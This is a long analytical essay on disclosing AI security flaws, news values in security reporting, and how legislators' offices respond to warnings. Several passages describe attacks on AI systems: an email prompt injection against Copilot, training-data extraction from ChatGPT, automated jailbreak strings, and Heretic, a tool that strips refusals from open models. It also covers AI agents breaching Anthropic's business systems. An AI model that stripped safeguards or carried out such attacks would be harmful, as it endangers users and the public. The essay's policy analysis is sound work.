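Many AI flaws go through the old system without trouble. In 2025 the security firm Aim found that an attacker could send an email that made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data when it read the message. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which has a CVE number and a severity score of 9.3, on its own servers. Reporting can also work for a hosted model. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got ChatGPT to output passages it had memorised in training, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, but cautioned that blocking their particular attack would not remove the memorised text from the model.

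Jailbreak tools fit this reporting system much worse. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested Heretic, a free program that alters an open model so that it no longer refuses requests. The Irish Times reprinted the newspaper's report as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The journalists removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes on ordinary hardware, and the altered model answered questions about poisons that the original refused. Heretic's author, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told them that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total.

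To file a normal flaw report, Alice would first have had to choose a recipient. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open models and found that refusal depended on much the same kind of internal feature in all of them, so the weakness belongs to no one company. GitHub hosts the Heretic program, Weidmann maintains it, and Hugging Face hosts many of the altered models, so each could claim that someone else was the proper recipient. Jailbreaks of closed models can also affect several companies at once. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to find text that defeated the refusals of open models, and some of it worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and, less often, Claude. They warned the companies before publishing. Each company could block the published strings, but the search could produce more.

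A deadline is also pointless for an open model, because its maker can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded. Makers could train future models to resist alteration, or leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with its open GPT-OSS models. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model trained that way might fail to notice when someone was using it for harm. Some earlier flaws, such as Spectre, also lacked complete repairs, but chipmakers and their customers at least agreed that Spectre was a defect. Weidmann, by contrast, regards removing refusals as the purpose of his program. In an NPR report published by Michigan Public as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), he said that models are tools and that a "very small set of entities" shouldn't decide what is acceptable. Security researchers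 also have legitimate uses for models without refusals, and police who want to simulate an attack may too.

Severity scoring fits AI flaws worst. The three damage questions in CVSS concern the system under attack, but a person who alters a model on their own computer has not attacked anyone's system. On a strict reading, the answer to all three is "none". The damage part of the formula is then 6.42 × (1 − 1³) = 0. The rules set the whole score to zero whenever that part is zero, so Heretic would be rated harmless.

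The danger depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing. The best open models have usually caught up with the leading closed ones within six to twelve months, so the same tool becomes more dangerous with each model release, even if Weidmann never updates it. A score fixed on the day of the report would soon be out of date.

Even confirming a report can be difficult. Rescorla notes that many models give different answers to the same input, so a developer who tries the reported prompt once and gets a refusal learns little. He also says that nobody yet knows how to entirely remove the risk of attackers provoking misbehaviour. For open models, he advises concentrating on reducing the harm that follows from misuse, for instance by making fraud harder. This work falls mostly to banks, police and legislators, who would not receive a flaw report.

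### What followed the report on Heretic

Alice shared its results with the newspaper without first telling Meta, Google or GitHub. A private warning would probably have achieved little. Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models". GitHub said it bans direct support for unlawful attacks but allows code that could be used to develop malware, because such code has educational value. Meta declined to comment, and none of the three companies announced a change.

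Some members of Congress already knew about stripped models. On 22 April, a month before the newspaper's report, the House Homeland Security Committee hosted a closed demonstration, according to a Politico article the committee reprinted as *ICYMI—Politico* (2026). The presenters came from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that works under an agreement with the Department of Homeland Security. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and said it answered in under three seconds. Andy Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, remarked on how easy most of the tools were to obtain. In Britain, the minister responsible also accepted that open releases may let malicious people remove safeguards, in a parliamentary answer of December 2025 (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and pointed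 to official guidance and to testing by the AI Security Institute.

On 4 June, ten days after the newspaper's report, Ogles's subcommittee held a public hearing on AI security. The witnesses listed in Hendrix's (2026) transcript included a vice president of Google, one of the companies whose models the testers had altered. Alice, GitHub and Hugging Face sent no witnesses. In its summary, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) highlighted American leadership in AI and the need for better basic security in state and local government. An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release and to measure their hacking abilities. Those tasks are separate from the question of whether someone can strip a model's refusals after release.

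On 1 September the committee invited NCITE back for an all-day exhibition. Don Bacon, whose Nebraska district includes the centre, tried the models there and had not known that such models existed, according to NCITE (2026). By then the April demonstration was more than four months old, and both the Financial Times and NPR had covered the subject. NCITE counts more than 5,000 models altered by this method, up from none in 2023. As of 3 August, the only enacted law in the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by the law firm Steptoe, was the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with sexual images published without consent.

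It is hard to trace any official act to the Financial Times report. The weakness reached Congress anyway, without the disclosure system, because a government department funded the researchers and a committee wanted to see their work.

### Three proposals, and how much of each exists

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025), written by 34 researchers, lawyers and security specialists, proposes a way for outsiders to report flaws in general-purpose AI systems. Reports would cover any flaw that affects safety, security or fairness, including flaws that no security engineer would call a vulnerability.

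Their first proposal is a standard report. The finder would record the exact version of the system, how to reproduce the behaviour, which of the developer's policies it breaks, how severe it is and how often it occurs. Frequency matters more for AI than for ordinary software because a model may misbehave only one time in fifty. The second proposal is legal protection. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow reasonable rules and not to close their accounts. They would also open their reporting programmes to a wide range of flaws. The third is a coordination centre, which would receive reports and pass them to every developer likely to have the same problem. Someone who found a jailbreak that works on five companies' chatbots would then file one report instead of five.

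The standard report exists as a template, but developers still use their own channels, and Anthropic alone has at least three. Its main bug bounty, which pays people who find flaws, covers only its infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks go to a separate email address. An invitation-only scheme, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement and restricts what they may say in public. Another document, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, governs the reports Anthropic sends to others. A researcher with a jailbreak that works on Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini would have to learn each company's channels and rules.

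Legal protection is more developed, at least for conventional security work. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law under which a jury convicted Morris. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear whether coaxing a chatbot into racist answers counts as security research. HackerOne, a platform that runs reporting schemes for many companies, has separate markers for programmes that protect security researchers and for those that protect AI researchers. In a May 2026 record, Anthropic (2026) had the first marker on its older reporting programme, but the second was blank. The company had by then merged that programme into its bounty, so the blank may mean only that nobody filled it in.

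The coordination centre is the least developed of the three. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large American developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses and threats. Competitors now share some reports this way, but outside researchers can't file reports with the forum, and the makers of the popular Chinese open models were not members. CERT/CC still coordinates between software makers and takes reports about AI products, though a model answering a question it should refuse is quite different from the flaws CERT/CC usually handles. A full coordination centre would help most with jailbreaks of hosted models, where each developer can at least add a filter. It would have done little about Heretic, because the companies concerned already knew about it.

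### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 a dispute over a more ordinary flaw tested the rules that do exist. Cathedral is a start-up that sells AI security tools to companies and the US government. Its founders used to work for the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led. Under Anthropic's bounty scheme, Cathedral's AI agents found a way into some of Anthropic's internal systems. The Washington Post saw a draft of Cathedral's report. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), in Chinese, is the fullest summary of the Post's article.

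The weakness was in business software that Anthropic and several other companies buy for administration and sales. The agents used it to reach meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records. It said customers' conversations with Claude, its AI systems' code and its model weights were untouched.

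*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) and *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) both put the speed in the headline. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to get through the company's own software. Both claims can be true, but a reader who sees only the headlines will think Anthropic's defences weaker than one who also knows about the failed attempts.

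The repair went well. Anthropic says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it cut off access the same day. It switched off the outside software until the supplier confirmed a fix, found no sign that anyone else had used the route, and informed federal officials. Someone was responsible for the flaw and could patch it, which is not the case for Heretic.

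Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of the bounty's rules, not fully disclosing what it had done inside the systems, and exaggerating the result's importance for national security. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible, as good practice requires, and argued that weaknesses in everyday business software could endanger the most advanced organisations. Both had an obvious interest in the dispute, since Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and Anthropic has customers to reassure. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Post's invitation. He thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem, that connections to outside software are hard for everybody to manage, and that Anthropic could have done better.

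Stamos had no formal role, and under the rules nobody else did either. Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also gives it sole discretion over whether a reported vulnerability exists. Such clauses protect a company from people who break in and later call it research. They also leave the judgement to the company that the finding embarrasses, which weakens its promise of legal protection because it can decide that the researcher no longer qualifies.

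Longpre and colleagues' standard report would have helped with the narrower disagreement, because it would have required Cathedral to list the systems it entered and what it opened. A neutral coordinator could have compared that list with Anthropic's logs and warned the software's other customers. Neither the report nor the coordinator would have settled whether the finding was a matter of national security. Officials had to judge that from a notice from Anthropic, and the public from a newspaper's account of Cathedral's draft.

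## How journalists choose which security stories to run

Besides a flaw in business software, the Cathedral story had AI agents, a link to Elon Musk and a famous victim to interest an editor. If the same agents had entered the same software at a regional building supplier, The Washington Post would probably not have run the story, even if they had reached more sensitive files.

### News values

Journalism researchers call the qualities that lead editors to choose one event over another "news values". Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge published the classic list in 1965, after studying how Norwegian newspapers covered foreign crises. *Much Ado About Hacking*, Buse and Meissner's study of newspapers in three countries, summarises the list and some later additions. An event is more likely to make the news if it is large, unfolds quickly enough for a daily paper, has one clear meaning and concerns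 people the readers feel close to. It also helps if the event is surprising but fits what readers already believe. Stories already in the news tend to stay there, and editors like a balanced mix of stories. In the Western press, powerful countries, famous people, a personal angle and bad news all help too. Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill later added the newspaper's own agenda and, once social media had arrived, whether people will share the story.

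If a researcher shows that an AI company's weights would be easy to steal but nobody has stolen them, journalists have no dated event, thief or victim to report, and the news is bad only if a theft follows. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI was a better story on nearly every count, although the hacker never reached the weights. It involved a hacker, a famous company and executives who had kept quiet about it, and headline writers could bring in China even though nobody had linked the hacker to the country.

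Jailbreak tools have an advantage with editors because reporters can try the tools themselves and write about the results. The Financial Times journalists who altered Meta's Llama 3.3 could report how long the change took and how the model answered questions about poisons. An attack that plants malicious code in a software package has a date and a culprit, but its first victims are programmers, and most readers have never heard of the package.

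The list of news values explains published stories rather too easily. It has more than a dozen values, so a scholar can find two or three in almost any article. Studies usually count only what newspapers printed, because nobody keeps a record of the pitches that editors turned down. The list also leaves out practical obstacles. A reporter may need several days and a willing expert to check a security finding, while another story needs only a phone call.

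Buse and Meissner collected articles about cyber threats from the websites of six leading newspapers, two each in Germany, Britain and the United States, between April 2017 and July 2018. They kept every second article that was mainly about the subject, which left 581. The sites had therefore run about 1,160 such articles in sixteen months, or roughly a dozen per site per month. Hacking was by far the most common topic in all three countries, and each country's newspapers focused on events at home. The two British newspapers accounted for 51.5% of the sample, perhaps partly because WannaCry struck the National Health Service during the period. So these editors did not find security itself too dull to print. But their articles rarely included advice on how readers could be safer, which is the useful part of many findings.

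The European Repository of Cyber Incidents, a research project, records attacks that have a political side and checks which ones the press in nine EU countries reported. According to its *EU Media Reporting Tracker*, these outlets covered only 6% of the incidents recorded since January 2023, and 12% of those that hit EU countries. The tracker leaves out articles behind paywalls, so the true shares are probably higher.

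Attacks that knock a website offline or deface it made up 30% of the incidents the press covered but only 15% of those in the database. Such attacks often do little lasting damage, but anyone who visits the site can see them. Across all incidents, press reports appeared an average of eight months after the attack began, so a quiet theft is no longer fresh by the time a reporter hears of it.

### Threat reports as advertising

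Journalists get much of their information about hacking from companies that sell protection against it. These companies publish free reports on attacks they have investigated, and scholars and officials rely on the same reports because there is often no other source. *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, examined 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018 and counted how many dealt with attacks on civil society, such as charities, activists and journalists. Security companies had written 629 of the reports, and independent research centres had written the other 71.

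Of the 629 company reports, 82 (13%) discussed attacks on civil society. Civil society was the main subject of only 22 (about 4%) and a secondary subject of 30, and the other 30 mentioned it in passing. Only eight company reports tracked how governments were using commercial spyware against particular targets, although by 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had found the infrastructure for such spyware in 51 countries.

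Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay propose a commercial explanation. Security companies sell detailed reports to subscribers and protection to large clients, and they publish free reports to attract both. Buyers can't easily measure how good a security company is, so companies show their skill by analysing clever attacks on important victims. A researcher at one leading firm told them that an attack needs something unique to get into a public report, such as a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix. Charities can rarely afford these companies' services, and attackers rarely need anything clever to get into a charity's email. No security company reported on one campaign against Tibetan activists, which Citizen Lab estimated cost about $1,000.

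The 13% share could simply reflect how rarely attackers target civil society, so the researchers also looked at particular hacking groups. APT28 works for Russian military intelligence. The security company SecureWorks found that 41% of the targets in one of the group's 2016 campaigns were military and 36% were activists, journalists and similar people. Yet only 15 of the 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and only two made it a priority. Another group, Tropic Trooper, had attacked Tibetan organisations, but none of the five company reports on it mentioned this, although one listed a web address containing "tibetnews" among the attackers' tools.

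A less cynical explanation is that companies mostly see what happens on their own customers' networks. The Tibetan web address counts against this in one case, but the study can't rule it out in general. The study acknowledges that its data don't establish causes and that independent centres have their own bias towards civil society. Deibert also directs Citizen Lab, whose work supplies much of the comparison. The basic finding still holds, because it doesn't depend on companies being dishonest. Even if every report is accurate, someone who reads them all will get the wrong idea of who is under attack.

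The same incentives apply to companies that sell AI security, including Alice and Cathedral. An AI agent that breaks into Anthropic shows what Cathedral's product can do. A list of firms that have not replaced their old access tokens would not impress anyone, even though an unrevoked key let attackers into LiteLLM a second time.

### What the press takes from the reports

Maschmeyer then studied the next step, from company report to newspaper, with Max Smeets and Christos Makridis. The three published their results in the *Journal of Peace Research*, and Maschmeyer and Smeets describe them in *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*. That article starts with two hacking operations reported by the Russian security company Kaspersky. In 2014 Kaspersky reported on The Mask, a spying campaign that had run since at least 2007, and called it the most advanced in the world. The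 press took little notice. In 2018 Kaspersky reported on Olympic Destroyer, which disrupted the computers of the Winter Olympics, and more than 2,000 news stories followed.

To see whether the contrast was typical, the researchers collected operations described in company reports and counted the news stories about each one. They then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how the number of stories changed with each of four characteristics of an operation while the other three stayed the same.

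| Characteristic | What the researchers expected | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Disruption and destruction get more stories than spying | More stories, but the difference was not statistically significant |
| Target | Politically or symbolically important targets get more | Military and financial targets got fewer |
| Technique | Operations that use zero-days get more | Significantly more |
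| Attacker | Russia, China, Iran and North Korea get more | No significant difference |

The zero-day result fits what Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay heard about the choices companies make. It also suggests that the typical AI security finding is less likely to get coverage. Neither the stolen token in the LiteLLM attack nor the weak passwords that let Claude models into real systems was a zero-day, though both worked.

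The later study's result for attackers covers only how the press treats operations that companies have already reported. Company reports on civil society were heavily weighted towards the West's rivals. Of the 40 attacks on civil society that companies traced to a government, 35 led to China, Russia or Iran, whereas independent centres also traced attacks to Ethiopia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and others. Editors may therefore print a slanted selection without adding any further slant towards Russia or China, because the reports that reach them are already slanted.

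Maschmeyer and Smeets call this a double bias. As a hypothetical example, suppose hackers attack 100 charities and 100 ministries, and security companies write up 10 of the attacks on charities and 50 of those on ministries. An editor who covers a tenth of these reports, with no preference for either target, will run one story about a charity and five about ministries, although the attacks were equally common. If the editor also prefers stories about zero-days, and hackers save those for ministries, the gap widens further.

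Operations that use zero-days may get more stories because reporters find them exciting or because security companies promote them harder, and these correlations can't separate the two explanations. The models also explain little of the variation in coverage, so much of what decides whether a story runs must lie outside the four characteristics. Other factors may include what else happened that day or whether a reporter knew someone at the security company.

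The sample also limits the results, because it includes only operations that were detected and that a company chose to publish. It leaves out weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited, such as a badly guarded store of model weights. The researchers didn't measure whether any officials read the stories. The study is therefore fair evidence about which attacks reporters like to cover, but only indirect evidence about why AI findings go unread in legislators' offices.

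### Flaws with names and logos

Researchers who want coverage can supply some of the missing news values themselves. In April 2014 the security company Codenomicon announced a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. The flaw let anyone on the internet read fragments of a server's memory, which might contain passwords. Its official name was CVE-2014-0160, but Codenomicon called it Heartbleed and gave it a professionally designed logo and its own website. Axios' *How Heartbleed turned vulnerabilities into brands* (2019) describes how the habit spread. When another serious flaw appeared later that year, one researcher joked on Twitter that "it's not big until there's a logo", and another supplied a logo and the name Shellshock.

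Pew Research Center's *Main Findings* (2014) reports a telephone survey of 1,501 American adults, taken two weeks after Heartbleed was announced. Of those surveyed, 60% had heard of Heartbleed, but only 19% had heard "a lot", compared with 46% for the tension between Russia and Ukraine. In earlier surveys, 51% had heard a lot about Edward Snowden's surveillance leaks and 88% about the school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut. Heartbleed got about as much notice as the nuclear negotiations with Iran.

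Public awareness of Heartbleed was remarkably high for a bug in encryption software. Among internet users, 39% said they had changed passwords or closed accounts because of it. Awareness was highest among people with a college education, at 77%, a group that includes most legislators and their staff. The bug's name doesn't fully explain this, since the flaw also affected Google, Facebook and Yahoo, and experts could tell people a simple way to respond. An advisory that tells programmers to specify the exact version of a package they install gives most people nothing to do.

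A catchy name is a poor guide to a security flaw's severity. Heartbleed scores 7.5 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the CVSS formula, because it lets attackers read data but not change it or shut the system down. Many unnamed flaws score 9.8. Heartbleed still deserved its fame because so many websites used OpenSSL, the software it affected. Other named flaws have been more famous than they deserved, such as Badlock, which researchers announced in 2016 with a full marketing campaign. Specialists found it much less alarming than its publicity suggested.

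Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system, dealt with 2,040 flaws in its own products in 2020. Looking back over the many flaws that were given names that year, it judged that only two deserved extra explanation for its customers. Tenable concluded in *Stop the Presses*, a 2019 post about interviews with security chiefs and analysts, that reporters cover flaws that are interesting but "not necessarily critical". Its example was a flaw in Confluence, an office program. The maker published a fix on 20 March 2019, but reporters covered the flaw only after attack code was public and attackers were using it.

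Red Hat and Tenable were both writing about their own business. Red Hat's customers call in alarm whenever a named flaw is on television, and Tenable sells software that helps companies decide what to fix first. Neither compared named and unnamed flaws in a random sample. Their evidence does agree with guidance from CERT/CC, which has no product to sell. CERT/CC answers "Maybe" to the question of whether names are good for security. It says a named flaw is technically no more dangerous, but the attention can force software makers to give it higher priority, regardless of which other flaws are delayed.

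Specialists disagree about whether naming a flaw helps get it fixed. Cris Thomas of IBM told Axios that his team rarely found Heartbleed or most other named flaws any more, but still found "boring old MS08-067 and MS17-010 all the time". MS17-010 is Microsoft's number for the fix that would have stopped WannaCry. Red Hat doubts that the names helped and notes that a 2017 scan still found more than 200,000 devices vulnerable to Heartbleed. Both could be right, since Thomas's team tests clients who pay for security and the scan covered everyone.

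### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, received wide news coverage under the name PHP2Shell. In principle, an attacker could use them to run any program on a website's server. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, released emergency fixes on 21 October. Pavur (2026), in *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*, recalls seeing the story on the front page of the New York Times website, and CBS, the Associated Press and the Guardian also covered it.

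*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside audit had found one of the two flaws in 2024. PHP's security team knew of no way to take over a server with it, and every possible repair risked breaking other people's software. The handful of volunteers and staff who knew enough to choose a repair had other work, and the repair stalled and restarted for months. In August 2026 a review by AI companies raised the alarm. The flaw had been dull for about two years before it became front-page news. This was partly because the dangers looked greater by August, and partly because of news values, including a catchy name, the number of websites and the part AI had played.

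The attacks began at once, but few succeeded. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by the next day. Banks and airlines in Japan had taken services offline as a precaution. Cybersecurity officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they had seen no attempt succeed. Within days attackers did break into a researcher's decoy servers, SC Media UK reported on 26 October, but there was still no sign of mass break-ins.

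Luitjes (2026), in *I want my Wednesday back*, explained why the attack would be hard to carry out unnoticed. A website runs many copies of PHP at once, and the attack code he examined had to get four requests in a row to the same copy. The attacker also had to know exactly which version of PHP was running on which system. Trying 50 common combinations of version and system against 1,000 possible numbers of copies takes 50,000 attempts. At ten seconds each, one after another, they would last nearly six days, and any site owner would notice the traffic. Luitjes, a freelance programmer, agreed that the flaw was critical and needed a prompt fix, but he objected to the AI security vendors telling everyone to install it within fifteen minutes.

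To test whether the public could exploit the PHP flaws, Pavur put a key to $500 in bitcoin on a cheap, unpatched server and posted a link on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers. Tens of thousands of people tried to take the money over about 26 hours. Two triggered the program that guarded the key, and one got the key out. Pavur concluded that the flaws were certainly exploitable, but that unskilled people with AI tools could "not yet" exploit them. Because he had left the server unpatched, fast patching elsewhere can't explain the low success rate. But $500 is a small prize, and a spy agency interested in one particular server might need only one person as good as the winner.

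In TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), published six weeks after the fixes, Alissa Irei was still asking whether the industry had overreacted. For understanding how findings reach officials, the order of events matters more than whether it did. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, mentioned a planning process before the fixes came out, and his agency was preparing for the flaws before newspapers had heard of them. Heavy coverage probably made website owners act faster and may have reached legislators, but the officials in charge of the response did not need it.

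### From a poisoned package to the general press

The LiteLLM attack of March 2026, by contrast, had real victims from the first day and no brand. After it was discovered on 24 March, PyPI, Trend Micro, InfoQ and Willison explained it to programmers, who could check their own machines and replace their keys.

The business press covered the story nine days later, when Mercor confirmed its breach to Nolan at *Fortune*. The Next Web then reported that Meta had frozen its work with Mercor. News values would predict this delay, because the story was at first about a package and only later about a company with famous customers. Readers of the later stories learned about a breach at a supplier and the danger to Meta's training secrets. Far fewer will have learned that most of the packages depending on LiteLLM would have accepted the bad release, which a legislator might have wanted to know.

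The reactions in those reports came from companies and lawyers. Governments sometimes respond to such attacks, usually with advice to administrators. In September 2025 a self-copying program spread through hundreds of packages on npm, JavaScript's equivalent of PyPI, and CISA issued an alert within about ten days. Senator Gillibrand introduced her bill, which includes a duty to report supply-chain compromises, ten weeks after the LiteLLM attack, but the timing alone doesn't show that the attack was the reason.

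Both kinds of story ran in October 2026. The New York Times put PHP2Shell on the front page of its website before anyone could name a victim. Coverage of LiteLLM's second compromise came from Arghire and The Hacker News, whose readers work in security.

### Whether louder coverage would help

Some researchers would say that cybersecurity has had far too much alarmist coverage. Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, has criticised "cyber-doom" scenarios, in which hackers shut down the power and the banks and society collapses. American officials have warned of a similar "cyber Pearl Harbor". Lawson compared such scenarios with the history of blackouts, natural disasters and wartime bombing, and found that people and institutions generally cope much better than the scenarios assume. He argues that this language pushes governments towards military responses and away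 from more likely problems. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay cite his work and suspect that security companies' reports contributed to the exaggeration.

The same argument applies to AI. Anyone with a finding about stolen model weights will be tempted to describe the worst thing a thief could do with them, because that gives an editor something to print. PHP2Shell shows some of the harm this can do. Japanese bank customers lost access to services over attacks that officials found no evidence of, and administrators who gave up their Wednesday to deal with it may be slower to respond next time.

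But exaggeration and neglect are separate faults, and the press can commit both at once. Lawson objects to how frightening the reported threats sound. The company reports on APT28 left out most of the group's attacks on civil society, however calmly they described the rest. Softer language about power cuts would not have added the Tibetan activists to those reports, and a more sober account of PHP2Shell would not by itself have drawn attention to LiteLLM's unpatched dependents.

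A finding also doesn't have to sound like a catastrophe to sound urgent. A reporter can say how many systems a flaw affects, whether anyone has exploited it and who can fix it, and all three facts were available for LiteLLM within days. It is less certain that editors would run such a story, since none of these studies tested that. Officials, at least, have managed this tone. In its alert on 21 October, CISA called for immediate patching of PHP and added that it had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws.

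## What makes a legislator's office respond to a warning

CISA wrote its PHP alert for people who run servers and told them to install the fix, so the alert contained nothing for a legislator to do. For a legislature to act on a security finding, somebody has to turn it into a request that a legislator can grant. The first person to judge that request is usually an assistant who also covers several other subjects.

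### Who reads the warning

A member of the US House of Representatives represents about 760,000 people and may employ up to 18 full-time and four part-time staff. Many of them work in the district, helping constituents with benefits, passports and visas. In Washington, an intern or junior correspondent opens most of the email, records its subject and sends a standard reply. Offices put their own constituents first, and many web forms reject addresses from outside the district, so a researcher in California may be unable to send a message to a committee chairman from New York. Requests for meetings go to the legislative assistant who covers the subject. If the assistant thinks the matter deserves the member's time, they write a short memo, which one or two senior staff may read before the member does.

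In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues surveyed staff who worked on child and family policy in 96 congressional offices. Of those who answered, 36 were legislative assistants and only three were chiefs of staff or their deputies. Fewer than one office in six employed anyone with a doctorate. Committee staff usually know their subjects better. Congress also had the Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff of about 140 wrote reports on new technology, until it ended the office's funding in 1995. A team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, now does some of the same work.

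State legislatures vary widely in how much staff they have. New Hampshire pays its 400 state representatives $100 a year and gives them no personal staff, while California's legislators work full time and have their own aides. A legislature without its own experts has to rely on outside ones. *Agenda Influence Under Information Asymmetry* (2026), a study of Congress, argues that how much committees rely on government agencies for information depends on the capacity of their own staff and on how long-established the subject is.

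A legislator's aide who receives a warning needs to know who is harmed, what the legislator can do about it and who else supports doing it. Harm to constituents usually matters more than harm to other people. *Bottom Up?*, an analysis of more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021, found that state legislators followed national debates but also took up local concerns and stories in the regional press.

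Legislators copy colleagues who know more than they do, so it matters who else supports a warning. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* reports that when a member joins a new committee in the middle of a term, the member's usual cosponsors start voting with them more often on bills in that committee's field. Convincing one member of the right committee may therefore do more than writing to every legislator. Some state lawmakers also share knowledge directly. According to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026), Democrats from several states swap bill language and notes on industry lobbying in a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators".

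PyPI's account of the LiteLLM attack is a good report, but it answers none of these questions for a legislator. A page for a legislator's assistant would be no more exciting, but it might start with Mercor and the 40,000 people in the class action, and give the number who lived in the member's state. It would include a request the member could act on, such as cosponsoring Gillibrand's bill, which would make the Defense Department's suppliers report supply-chain compromises. It would also name a local company or trade association that agreed with the request.

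Companies can pay people to write for legislators' offices, and most researchers can't. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry might bend regulation in its favour. Fifteen mentioned influencing the agenda and nine mentioned managing information. These were opinions rather than measured effects, but legislators have made similar complaints. One legislator interviewed for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* said, "It would be great if academics contacted us more", and added that the office's bill ideas came from lobbyists instead. Tech Policy Press (2026) reported that Google, Amazon, Meta and TikTok had elaborate displays at the 2026 summit of state legislators, while groups such as Data & Society, a research institute, had more modest booths.

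### An experiment with 7,300 emails

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, tested whether legislators respond better to stories or to facts. They worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of more than 7,300 US state legislators, nearly all there are, and reported the results in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). The emails combined three kinds of content with two framings, making six versions, and about 1,200 offices received each one. The versions were assigned at random, so any sizeable difference in response should come from the emails themselves.

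In the Schiffs' experiment, every office got an email inviting the legislator to a webinar in December 2021. Some emails told a story, either about growing competition between the United States and China or about Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested for theft after facial recognition software picked out his photograph. Others gave neutral, factual information about AI with a fact sheet. Both kinds of email stressed either economic and technological competition or AI's social and ethical effects. The control group got a description of the think tank and a link to its website. The Schiffs counted an office as engaged if somebody clicked through to the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar.

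Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group and stories raised it by 34%. The Schiffs treat the two as equally effective, since the gap is too small to show that stories work better. The ethical framing did as well as the economic one in both parties. Offices engaged more with a dry fact sheet than with an email about the sender, but that is a weak test, and the experiment doesn't show how many would read a warning about a Python package.

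Percentages like these can mislead, because a 34% increase on a small number is still small. The Schiffs' abstract and their article about the study give the increases without the control group's rate, so readers can't directly work out how many offices they represent. A similar trial gives an idea of the scale. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, emailed 6,509 state legislators about child abuse and other childhood trauma. About 18.7% viewed an email, 3.2% clicked on the link and 0.3%, roughly 20 people, asked to consult the researcher.

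If the Schiffs' control group also responded at 3.2%, expert information added about nine responding offices per 1,000 and stories added about eleven. If the control rate was 10%, the gains were 28 and 34. Stories could have engaged half of the offices only if the control rate was above 37%, which is twice the share of legislators who even viewed the emails on childhood trauma. So most offices very probably ignored every version.

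Purtle and colleagues' trial also tested the advice to make a warning local. In the first round, emails with figures for the legislator's own state and the cost to its public services had the highest view rate, at 22.8%, compared with 18.5% for emails with national figures. Emails with state figures but no costs had the lowest, at 14.8%, so a local angle isn't enough by itself. Including costs helped only among Democrats, and it didn't increase clicks or requests for advice. The differences were no longer significant once the researchers accounted for having randomised whole states rather than single offices.

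In the Schiffs' experiment, offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged much more. Schiff and Schiff call this a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most. Offices also engaged more in states that had not yet legislated on AI. That result may no longer hold, because the emails went out a year before ChatGPT. By March 2026 state legislators were introducing thousands of AI bills, so few states can still be new to the subject. AI policy has also become more partisan. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a later study that combined a survey of 129 state legislators with cases from Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, examines how partisanship took hold after early AI policymaking that looked bipartisan.

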